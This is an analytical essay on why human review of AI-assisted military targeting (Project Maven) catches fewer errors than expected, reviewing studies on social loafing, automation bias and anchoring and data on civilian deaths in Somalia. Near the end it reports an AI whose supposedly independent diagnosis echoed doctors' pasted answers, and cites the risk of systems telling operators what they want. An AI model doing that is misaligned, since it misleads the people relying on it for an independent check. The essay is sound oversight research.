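At least one experiment found a loss proportionally as large as a fall from 80 to 60 percent. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the job of watching an automated system and expected no individual feedback cross-checked it less and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Even the combined results of those sharing the job were no better than one person's. Psychologists call this drop in effort *social loafing*. When participants expected individual feedback, they performed about as well as people working alone, and having a partner became an advantage.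 *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* reports a similar pattern, in which people with a partner were more likely to miss unexpected failures.

The tasks in this research resemble factory work more than targeting. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, for example, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey gave 36 people three jobs modelled on those in a chemical plant's control room, including monitoring a highly reliable process. But in two of the experiments, work passed from one reviewer to the next, as a targeting file does.

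In an experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022), two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. People in the second position, who could see that their partner made almost no mistakes, checked less often over time. They missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check alone. Checking work that is nearly always right seldom finds a defect, so the decline in checking was not simple laziness.

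In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had a robot do the first check. They asked students to find cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards, and analysed the results of 42 students. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that the students moved with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each board they uncovered and how long they took. One group worked alone. The other received boards on which the robot had already marked defects, and had to add any it had missed.

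The robot marked every defect in the first 240 pictures, then missed five in the last 80. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average (missing 16 percent), while people working after the robot found 3.3 (missing 34 percent). Yet both groups uncovered almost all of each board, took their time and rated their own effort as high. In its summary of the study, the British Psychological Society describes "inattentive processing", in which people look at something without consciously taking it in. If reviewers of target files do the same, a headquarters will not detect it by logging the minutes they spend on each file.

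Another possible explanation is that the people working after the robot missed the later defects because they had stopped expecting any, not because they left the work to the robot. They had gone through 240 pictures with no unmarked defects, while the people working alone saw a defect in about one picture in four. Individual feedback might help with loafing, but planting known errors in the files would help more if the problem is that errors are rare. A targeting staff could have both problems, since most files are probably right.

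The robot and the person together still found about 22 of the 24 defects in the last 80 pictures. The robot marked 19, and people found an average of 3.3 of the remaining five. People working alone would have found about 20 if they had caught 84 percent of the 24. The human check helped, but it removed fewer of the robot's errors than one would have expected from a test of people working alone.

The participants were students in a single session who knew that researchers were watching. Cymek told Robohub that the laboratory setting was the main limitation and that the idea needs testing on skilled workers. The researchers expect motivation to fall further in long, routine shifts with little feedback. That is plausible, but an officer who could kill the wrong people has a stronger reason to stay alert than a student looking at circuit boards.

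Studies of aircrews give some evidence about professionals. *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?* (Pinker) quotes Cymek as saying that when two pilots monitor a dashboard, "they each reduce their effort". *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with individuals on a simulated flight task. The automated aid sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave an instruction that other information contradicted. Crews missed unreported problems and followed wrong instructions as often as individuals did. Training about automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but no better at noticing unreported problems.

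In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues then tested professional aircrews and again found that a second person did not remove the bias. Two people who read the same panel and talk to each other can easily share a mistake. Neither training nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation helped. Some crews that received a false engine-fire warning later remembered other signs of a fire that the simulator had never displayed.

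One likely reason the bridge teams in the previous section caught nearly all their errors is that they used each other's work instead of repeating it. The plotter had to draw a line with the bearing taker's number, and a bad number spoiled the drawing within a minute or so. Bakx (2010) suggests in *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration* that the two pilots of an Apache helicopter can also benefit from each other's presence when enemy troops are hard to recognise. A targeting staff may therefore gain more from a colleague who has to use the file, for example to plan the approach to the warehouse, than from another signature on the same form.

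### Sagan's argument against adding guards

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article about protecting nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued more generally that hiring more guards can make a site less secure. An extra guard may be a thief, or may fail for the same reason as the others. Guards may leave the work to one another. Managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

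Anyone with permission to correct a target file can also put a mistake into it, perhaps by "fixing" a coordinate that was right. Adding reviewers therefore carries a risk similar to that of adding guards. If one guard in a thousand would help a thief, a site with ten guards has about a 1 percent chance of employing such a person, and a site with 50 has about a 5 percent chance. Reviewers are unlikely to be traitors, but the chance that one of them introduces a mistake also grows with their number.

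Sagan's point about risk-taking is probably the most important one for targeting. Suppose headquarters adds a second independent reviewer and sees wrong strikes per batch fall from four to 0.8. It then feels safe enough to loosen the software's cut-off, and wrong nominations rise from 20 to 100. Each reviewer passes 20% of wrong nominations, so the two together will pass 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, as many as one reviewer passed before. The looser list may also contain more real targets, so the commander may be happy with the trade. But adding the reviewer will then have led to more strikes without making civilians safer.

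Sagan's article explains how redundancy can fail but does not estimate how often it does, and it does not imply that a nuclear site should have only one guard. It is a reason to ask how people will change their behavior once they know another check exists.

### AI that nominates and AI that checks

Software that detects people and vehicles can be used to stop a strike as well as to start one. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, describes a US drone strike that was about to begin when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him. When the military later ran Maven on the same video, the software detected the shepherd in less than a second.

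*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a contrasting case from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. While most US surveillance was pointed at his compound, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

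In both cases the software found something people had overlooked. The detection was a reason to hold fire in the shepherd's case, but it led to an attack at Barisha.

A mediocre detector is less dangerous to civilians when it checks targets that people have nominated than when it nominates targets itself, because each false detection it nominates becomes a wrong target unless somebody catches it. If the detector only checks and wrongly flags a nomination, the military loses time and perhaps a real target, which may matter a great deal to the troops whom that target threatens.

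Even an imperfect automatic check can make people less careful. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 percent of 20 wrong targets, and software independently catches half of those the reviewer misses. Two get through, compared with four without the software. If the reviewer starts to rely on the software and catches only 60 percent, four get through (20 × 0.4 × 0.5), as many as without the software. A tool that only raises objections might reduce people's care less than one that also displays "no civilians detected", although people could come to treat the absence of an objection as clearance.

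Many supporters of military AI hope that it will protect civilians. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict says it could help militaries improve their record, though she wants humans to remain accountable. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports a bolder claim by a member of the Maven team, who said that the ten civilians killed in a 2021 US drone strike in Kabul would have lived if the military had put AI on drone video sooner. That depends on what went wrong, because a detector could help a crew that had not seen the people but would do little for a crew that saw them and took them for somebody else.

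A software check is also no more independent than the information it uses. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes a possible safeguard in which an operator asks an AI to check its own answer before giving it. That may catch slips, but the same model, with the same training and database, will probably rely on the same stale record. A rival company's model might do so too if it reads that database. A much simpler program could be a better check on the ten sheds if it compared the date of each record with the latest pictures and flagged every building that had changed.

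### Evidence first or recommendation first

A reviewer's independence also depends on what she sees first. One reviewer of the warehouse file looks at the pictures of the trucks and writes down what she thinks they show before reading the system's assessment, "active, rockets probable". Another reads the assessment first, so she already knows what she is supposed to find when she looks at the same pictures. Seifert and Hutchins worried that bearing takers might likewise read a scale to match the answer they expected.

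If the first reviewer agrees with the system, the commander has learned something, because that reviewer could easily have written "pipes". Agreement from the second reviewer is weaker evidence. The people who worked after the robot in *Lean back or lean in?* were in the second reviewer's position, since they saw the robot's marks as they began to search. The study had no group that searched first and saw the marks afterwards, so it doesn't show how much the order matters. A fair test would compare those two groups.

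Looking at the evidence first takes longer, and a reviewer with 400 pictures may never reach the two that matter unless software points to them. Looking first also fails if the software has chosen which pictures she sees. If it selects the six that best support its recommendation, she can examine them with an open mind and still be misled, because a seventh picture contains the fact that would have changed her opinion. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* includes a call for commanders to have access to the intelligence behind their strikes. That access would have to include the pictures the system left out.

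A headquarters might save time by reviewing only a random sample of files this way. That would be a good habit but a slow way to measure error. If 20 of 1,000 files are wrong, a sample of 50 contains one of them on average, and often none. Planting files with known errors would give an answer sooner, but staff would have to make very sure they removed those files before anyone ordered a strike.

### How accurate Maven is

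These calculations need real error rates, and the best-known ones are old. In tests that became public in early 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps.

Maven scored lower than the analysts, at 60 percent against 84, but a weaker detector can still improve a team. If these figures are the shares of real objects found, and the misses were independent, both would miss only 0.4 × 0.16, or 6.4 percent, of the objects, and together they would find nearly 94 percent. If Maven found only objects that the analysts also found, the total would stay at 84 percent. We can't tell from the published figures which was closer to the truth. Kraus reports at least one raid in which a Maven algorithm noticed a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen.

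Whether a further check catches errors also depends on the order of work. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which the software proposed a target, a decommissioned tank, and asked soldiers to confirm it. After they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Because the soldiers were reviewing a recommendation, a test of analysts searching for tanks by themselves would not show how often the soldiers would have caught a mistake.

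Newer publications give more figures, though most describe older models or particular conditions. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models' success rates fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In March 2026, Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* reported that Maven's accuracy could fall to 30 percent or less in desert terrain. Long after Maven reached Ukraine, it still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, so a search of a 20-square-kilometre town would have produced about 200 false detections.

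These numbers may not be comparable, since "accuracy" can mean either precision or recall. None is a reliable guide to the system that US forces used against Iran. Manson describes engineers retraining the algorithms overnight for Ukraine, and CSIS writes that Maven has by all accounts improved dramatically since the 2023–2024 exercises. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), describes the detections as highly accurate. Neither CSIS nor the NGA page gives a current error rate.

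Officials give more precise figures for speed. In 2025 the agency's director said that one unit's targeting cell had gone from taking hours to taking minutes in an exercise, according to Breaking Defense (2025). GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's warning that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding as the process speeds up.

The drop from Afghanistan to the Philippines also matters because a model's errors can come all at once. A tired person makes occasional mistakes, but a model that cannot recognize objects in snow may fail on every picture taken after a snowfall. A system could make five errors per thousand files for months and then 300 in its first week somewhere new. By then, its reviewers would have learned to expect good work, like the students who had watched the robot mark 240 pictures without a miss. Kraus quotes an officer who described a rapid rhythm of "Accept. Accept.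 Accept." when agreeing with the algorithm.

### What happened in Somalia

Nobody has published the ideal evidence, a comparison of similar strikes with and without AI. The closest substitute comes from Somalia, where the U.S. military introduced Maven in December 2017. Shabibi's analysis for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, came out in November 2026, on the same day as a partner version, The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The strike and casualty counts below are from a summary, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the rates and ratios are calculated from those counts.

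| | Two years before Maven | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes that harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the higher rate. The change in the rate is also weaker evidence than it looks. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31, so few cases that the difference could easily be chance. One very bad strike can also change the average number of deaths.

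Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the standard for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. General Donald Bolduc, who had commanded US special operations forces in Africa, described in The Intercept (2020) how the burden of proof for strikes had changed. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that the new rules also required less vetting by other agencies.

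US strikes in Somalia therefore lost some human checks just as Maven was introduced there. The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* reports that a strike analyst who served there in 2018 said there was "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes". The loss of checks would probably have let more errors through even without Maven.

The earlier period is also an imperfect baseline. The War Horse, a military news site, reports that the Obama administration widened the authority for strikes in 2016, and Trump's looser rules took effect before Maven arrived. Some of the 64 earlier strikes therefore happened under rules much like those for the later ones.

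It is also unclear how much anyone used Maven at first. Kraus reports from Manson's book that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it sometimes helped them detect people and vehicles, although more than half of its detections were wrong. Some of the strikes in the "after" column may therefore have involved no more AI than those in the "before" column.

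Shabibi's main conclusion, that there is no evidence early AI reduced harm, is fair. But it does not follow that Maven caused the increase, and The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed. Still, finding more targets was one of Maven's purposes, and a more accurate system can lead to more civilian deaths if it makes many more strikes possible. If civilian deaths per strike fell by half and the number of strikes tripled, total civilian deaths would rise by 50 percent.

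Even the number of errors depends on who counts them. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths over the whole campaign since 2007, while US forces have confirmed five, too few to show any trend. The 104 deaths in the Maven analysis exceed Airwars' lower estimate for the entire campaign, so the two totals probably count deaths by different rules, and combining them would be a mistake.

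The basic obstacle to a better comparison is that the military may not know which strikes used AI. In February 2024, US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said computer vision had helped find targets. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a spokesperson said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting. They then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed al-Rawi was one of those the technology officer had described.

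## Deference to machines and to colleagues: the experiments

When a command cannot tell which strikes used AI, outsiders cannot use its records to measure how often officers accepted the software's output without checking it. Most of the evidence on this kind of deference comes from experiments whose participants were mostly students, doctors or members of the public.

*Deference* means accepting the conclusion of a person or machine instead of examining the evidence oneself, whether or not that is reasonable. A reviewer who signs the warehouse file because the summary reads "active, rockets probable" has deferred to the person or machine that wrote it. Her reason for deferring matters because a remedy for one kind of deference may do nothing for another.

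### Five reasons to accept a conclusion

Suppose the reviewer thinks the shapes under the tarpaulins look like pipes but signs anyway, because she assumes the system is more reliable than she is. If its record does not justify that much trust, she has shown *automation bias*. Psychologists call her mistake, acting on wrong advice, a *commission error*. If she had overlooked the clinic two streets away because the system did not flag it, she would have made an *omission error*.

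*Complacency in monitoring* is a loss of attention. For example, after 200 good files, a reviewer stops opening the pictures, though she may have no opinion about whether the system is better than she is. Complacency leads to omission errors, so it overlaps with automation bias, and accurate software can make it worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review in which people made more errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

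In *obedience to rank*, the reviewer still believes the trucks carry pipes but keeps quiet because the general has said he wants the warehouse gone. People may also treat software as a superior. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that users may feel less responsible for harm when they see an interface as a legitimate authority.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) defines *anchoring* as relying too heavily on an initial suggestion. A reviewer who reads a machine's estimate of 90 percent before looking at the pictures might settle on 80, when she would have said 60 from the pictures alone. A colleague's written guess could have the same effect.

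*Justified reliance* is accepting a conclusion because its source is better placed to know. Suppose the reviewer is right about such warehouses with probability *a* and the system with probability *b*, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, and the chance that it is the system is

*b*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *b*)]

If an operator is right 70 percent of the time and the system 90 percent, the system is right in about 79 percent of their disagreements, so she should normally follow it. If the system is right only 60 percent of the time, that figure falls to 39 percent and she should trust herself. She needs some idea of both error rates to know which case applies. She may not need to know much more about the system, since Wood and Rebera argue that people with good judgment can use even an opaque system responsibly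 if they know a minimum about how it works.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) gives a good example of useful reliance on AI in court work. People reviewing rulings against defendants who never answered a lawsuit followed some of an AI assistant's wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more accuracy from its right recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones. But a system that is better on average may still lack a fact that matters. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) point out that full automation may not be the best choice when people have information the AI lacks. For example, an analyst may have just learned that a furniture firm rented the warehouse.

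The opposite failure is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. If a reviewer with a poor record insists that the objects are pipes when a well-tested system identifies them as rockets, the rockets may go on to hit the port. Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship Vincennes as a real case of a crew rejecting correct output (see the next section).

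In a real headquarters these motives are usually mixed. An experimenter can separate some of them by keeping the content the same and changing one thing, such as whether the advice comes from a machine or a person, or whether people see it before or after the evidence. Few experiments on decision aids vary the adviser's rank.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment she ran with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick and published with them in 1999. Eighty students each sat alone at a screen divided into four parts. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a coloured button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. The eight simulated flights, each just over eight minutes long, included 100 events that required attention.

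Half the students also had an automated aid, which announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told them that the aid might miss an event or give a wrong instruction, but that the other instruments were always right. The students could therefore check any prompt by looking at another part of the screen. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six false prompts.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
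|---|---|---|
| Missed, of six events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| False prompts followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | None given |
| Correct, of the 88 other events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Almost a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six false prompts, but the students with the aid still did better overall. People who cite this experiment as a warning often leave out the overall result, which is in the last row of the table.

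Whether the aid helped overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Students with the aid gave about 11.2 more correct answers on ordinary events than students without it, but 2.3 fewer on events the aid failed to announce and 3.9 fewer on false prompts. If following a false prompt is more than about 2.3 times as bad as any other mistake, the students without the aid did better. In targeting, following a false prompt could mean bombing the wrong building, so a headquarters could process more files correctly with software and still do more harm.

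The students followed most of the aid's false prompts even though they guessed it was about 82 percent accurate. It was actually right 94 percent of the time. Students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The counts alone do not show whether those who followed a false prompt disbelieved the gauge or never looked at it. The joystick task took a lot of attention, so some may have been too busy to check.

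In the team's comparison of crews and individuals, described in the previous section, training students about automation bias reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Trained students followed an average of 2.59 of six false prompts, compared with 3.84 for students given the usual instructions. Students told that they must verify every prompt followed an average of 3.31, but the difference from the usual instructions could be due to chance.

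Experienced pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) reports on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire. The pilots said afterwards that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire. A survey asking how they would respond to such a warning would therefore have wrongly suggested that they would not act on it alone.

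### Which kinds of accountability helped

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested accountability as a remedy with professional pilots and found that imposing it made no significant difference to performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. This doesn't prove that feeling accountable caused the checking, because a conscientious pilot might well do both.

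Accountability imposed from outside has helped elsewhere. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was 60 or 80 percent reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among participants who were held accountable. However, stressing to users that they were responsible did not help in a hiring experiment described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*.

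The studies differ in too many ways for us to tell why their results conflict. Pilots who felt more responsible checked more, but a signature line on a target file is closer to accountability imposed from outside than to that sense of responsibility. Commanders should not assume that requiring a signature makes anyone examine the images more carefully.

### The West Point study

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took an online survey in which they had to say whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail.

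After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet judged ten aircraft, with a time limit of ten or seven seconds and part of the picture obscured. In most rounds, the cadet then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training, and they varied at random whether the advice was right. The cadet saw a reminder of the first answer and could keep or change it. In the remaining rounds, the cadet received no advice and the first answer stood.

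The researchers drew their comparison group from an identical experiment that Horowitz and Kahn had run in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. The group consisted of the 702 participants who had attended university and were 25 or younger. To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the five easier rounds, where all three features were visible enough for participants to check the advice.

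| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with an algorithm | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of easier rounds where the algorithm was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of all easier rounds with an algorithm | 44.4% | 45.1% |

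The adjusted estimates are the most useful, because people can follow wrong advice only when they receive it. Their 95 percent confidence intervals run from 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The adjustment accounts for practice scores, sex, age, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it.

The aversion figures are much less informative. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and an algorithm gave advice in about 44 percent of rounds, so about 520 easier rounds should have included advice. The 516 rounds counted must therefore include nearly all of these, whether or not the algorithm disagreed with the cadet. The advice was right in roughly half, or about 258, and the researchers counted 229 of those as rejections. For all 229 to be rejections, cadets would have had to start with the wrong answer in almost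 nine out of ten rounds with correct advice, which is hard to believe given that they scored 77 percent in practice. In most of the 229, the algorithm probably agreed with a cadet who was already right and had nothing to change.

Kahn and colleagues' counts do not support their conclusions that people discount correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice, and that cadets are as averse to algorithms as the public. A better measure would use only the rounds in which correct advice contradicted the participant's first answer.

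The practice scores also complicate the comparison of automation bias between cadets and the public. The public scored 52 percent in practice, when guessing would have scored about 50. Somebody who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice, even from a poor source, so some of what the researchers counted as bias may have been a sensible response to not knowing the answer. The gap between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

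More encouragingly, the cadets responded to the adviser's record, switching answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. They switched about as often for an algorithm (6.5 percent) as for a human analyst (6.1 percent). The matched public switched more often, at 12.1 percent for the algorithm and 11.1 percent for the analyst, and barely responded to the adviser's record. The difference between algorithm and analyst was not significant in either group. The overall switching rates in the article's summary tables are higher, at 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, but the cadets are well below the public on both sets of figures.

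The experiment's main comparison leaves out the rounds with a human adviser. The same people might have followed a wrong human analyst about as often as a wrong algorithm. If so, "automation bias" may be too narrow a term for what the experiment measured, and training people to be wary of machines would address only part of the problem.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI probably explain the cadets' better results, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public sample, were more likely to study science or engineering, and came from one country. Women made up 28 percent of the cadets, compared with 57 percent of the public sample. The cadets also took the survey three years later, after language models had become familiar. A stronger test would randomly assign some cadets to receive the training and others to wait for it.

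The task was also very different from work in a headquarters. Mistakes had no lethal consequences, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets whom the course director invited completed the survey, for a bonus of 0.1 percent of the course's points. The limit of ten or seven seconds put some pressure on them, but not the kind that builds over a 12-hour shift with a superior waiting. Because every correction came after a piece of advice, the experiment could not measure omission errors. Each cadet worked alone, with the evidence and the adviser's description on the screen, whereas an approving commander usually gets information that has already passed from one person to another.

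### Asking for a person's own view first

The cadets had committed themselves to an answer before they saw any advice. Many people recommend this as a protection against anchoring, and there is some support for it. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated a quantity after seeing an irrelevant high or low number either before or after the background information. The researchers measured how far each estimate got from that number towards the true value:

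distance covered = |estimate − anchor| ÷ |true value − anchor|

People who saw the number first covered 51 percent of the distance, and people who saw it afterwards covered 68 percent. Seeing the number later reduced its influence but did not remove it. The effect size reported in the paper does not match those averages, so the direction of the result deserves more trust than its exact strength.

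Machine advice has considerable influence on people even after they have given their own answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. On average they moved about halfway towards the recommendation, so an expert who first said 40 percent and saw a recommendation of 60 would end up near 50. They moved towards it whether it was better or worse than their own estimate, and time pressure appeared to strengthen this effect.

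In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 employed adults in South Korea chose how to invest a pension, then were randomly shown either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation. About 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into their final portfolios. The people in both experiments were blending two opinions, which is often sensible when neither is certain. But an officer who has to approve or reject a strike has no option in between.

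In the first experiment in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people saw eight pictures for less than a second each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and said from memory whether it showed enemies. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

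When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 percent to 54 percent. Reversing at random at the same rate would have lowered it to about 46 percent, so they kept some ability to tell good advice from bad. But they would have done much better by ignoring the robot. People who changed their answer had been less sure of it at first than those who kept theirs.

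People who rated the robot as more intelligent were also more likely to give in to it. The researchers take this as a sign that people followed it at least partly because they thought it was competent, not only because it seemed to have authority. But the pictures flashed by too quickly for anyone to check them again, and the robot gave no indication of how often it was wrong. In the West Point task, by contrast, people could still compare the aircraft's features with a guide. Committing to an answer first seems to be weak protection against deferring to the machine when a person has no good evidence for that answer.

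Unlike the circuit-board experiment, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared seeing the AI's opinion first with giving one's own judgment first. It tested 70 doctors on difficult cases. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent and those who gave their own diagnosis first scored 82 percent, a difference that was not significant. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, who scored 75 percent.

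On final diagnoses and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first did almost nine points better. This does not mean that a targeting staff should show the recommendation first. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so being drawn towards its answer usually helped. Everett and colleagues did not set out to test cases where the AI is confidently wrong, which is when a second opinion matters most.

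They also found that doctors' answers can influence the AI's. The AI was instructed to assess each case itself before considering the doctor's view, but doctors pasted their answers in along with the case. In 48 percent of a sample of those cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's first diagnoses, compared with 3 percent when the AI had not seen them. If a targeting officer types "probably rockets" before asking a language model for a second opinion, the model's agreement may be very weak evidence. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military software by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, lists this tendency to give operators the answers they want among the ways such systems could fail. A headquarters that wants two independent opinions has to withhold the first from both the model and the reviewer.

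What the AI shows a person may matter as much as when it shows it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged the accuracy of answers with different kinds of AI help. When the model was wrong, showing its evidence, reasoning and verdict together cut the odds of a correct judgment by about half compared with no help. Showing a verdict with a confidence score cut them by about 30 percent. Help that left out the verdict did no statistically significant harm, though performance was slightly lower. In this experiment, a wrong verdict did the most damage when it came with an explanation, even though explanations are supposed to help people catch errors.

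Hiding the model's answer can also make people less accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two kinds of help on 122 questions on which the model's confidence was low. Showing people the model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17 points when the model was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. Giving people smaller parts of the problem, without the model's answers, avoided that imbalance. But on the questions the model got right, these people scored 25 points lower than those who saw its two best answers, and about eight points lower than those who had no help.

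A middle course is to show the recommendation but make people question it. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), users became better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice when the system prompted them with reflective questions, although they still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. In the warehouse case, the system could prompt the reviewer to consider what else might explain the shapes under the tarpaulins before she can approve the file.

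### When the advice comes through a colleague

In all these experiments, the person deciding knew that the advice came from a machine, or at least what kind of adviser had supposedly given it. On a targeting staff, a captain may read the system's assessment, accept it, and tell the commander, "We think it's rockets." The commander then hears the machine's advice as a colleague's opinion. No published experiment appears to have directly tested how commanders, or anyone else, respond to advice that a colleague has already accepted from a machine.

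The closest evidence is about whether advice is labelled as human or AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) includes an analysis of data from a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Daneshjou, Gerstenberg and Zou, in which people revised their beliefs by similar amounts under either label. The West Point results are consistent with this. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people talked to a language model, another person or nobody before dividing a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither the AI's nor the human's advice changed how they divided the money. That choice depended on values rather than a hidden fact that an adviser could get right, so the study is weak evidence about judgments involving rockets.

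If labels make so little difference, one might expect the captain to make little difference too. But a colleague who has accepted the advice adds something that a label does not, which is the appearance of a second opinion. Suppose the commander starts out thinking rockets and pipes are equally likely, and the system is right 80 percent of the time. Its report raises the chance of rockets to 80 percent. If the captain is also right 80 percent of the time and reached the same conclusion independently, the chance rises to 94 percent:

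0.8 × 0.8 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94

If the captain only repeated the system's conclusion, the commander's confidence should stay at 80 percent. Suppose he counts the harm of hitting the wrong building as nine times the value of destroying the rockets. By the formula given earlier, he should strike only if he is more than 90 percent sure. An honest misunderstanding about whether the captain had looked at the pictures could therefore decide whether he bombs the warehouse.

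A colleague could also weaken the machine's influence. If the system gives a 90 percent chance of rockets and the captain's own estimate is 50, she might move halfway towards the system's figure, as the pathologists did, and report 70. A commander who also started at 50 and moved halfway towards her figure would finish at 60. But if she reports "rockets" without the percentage, he may treat a doubtful conclusion as a firm one. Whether a staff weakens or strengthens the effect of a mistake probably depends on how its members report doubt, which experiments on one person at a time cannot measure.

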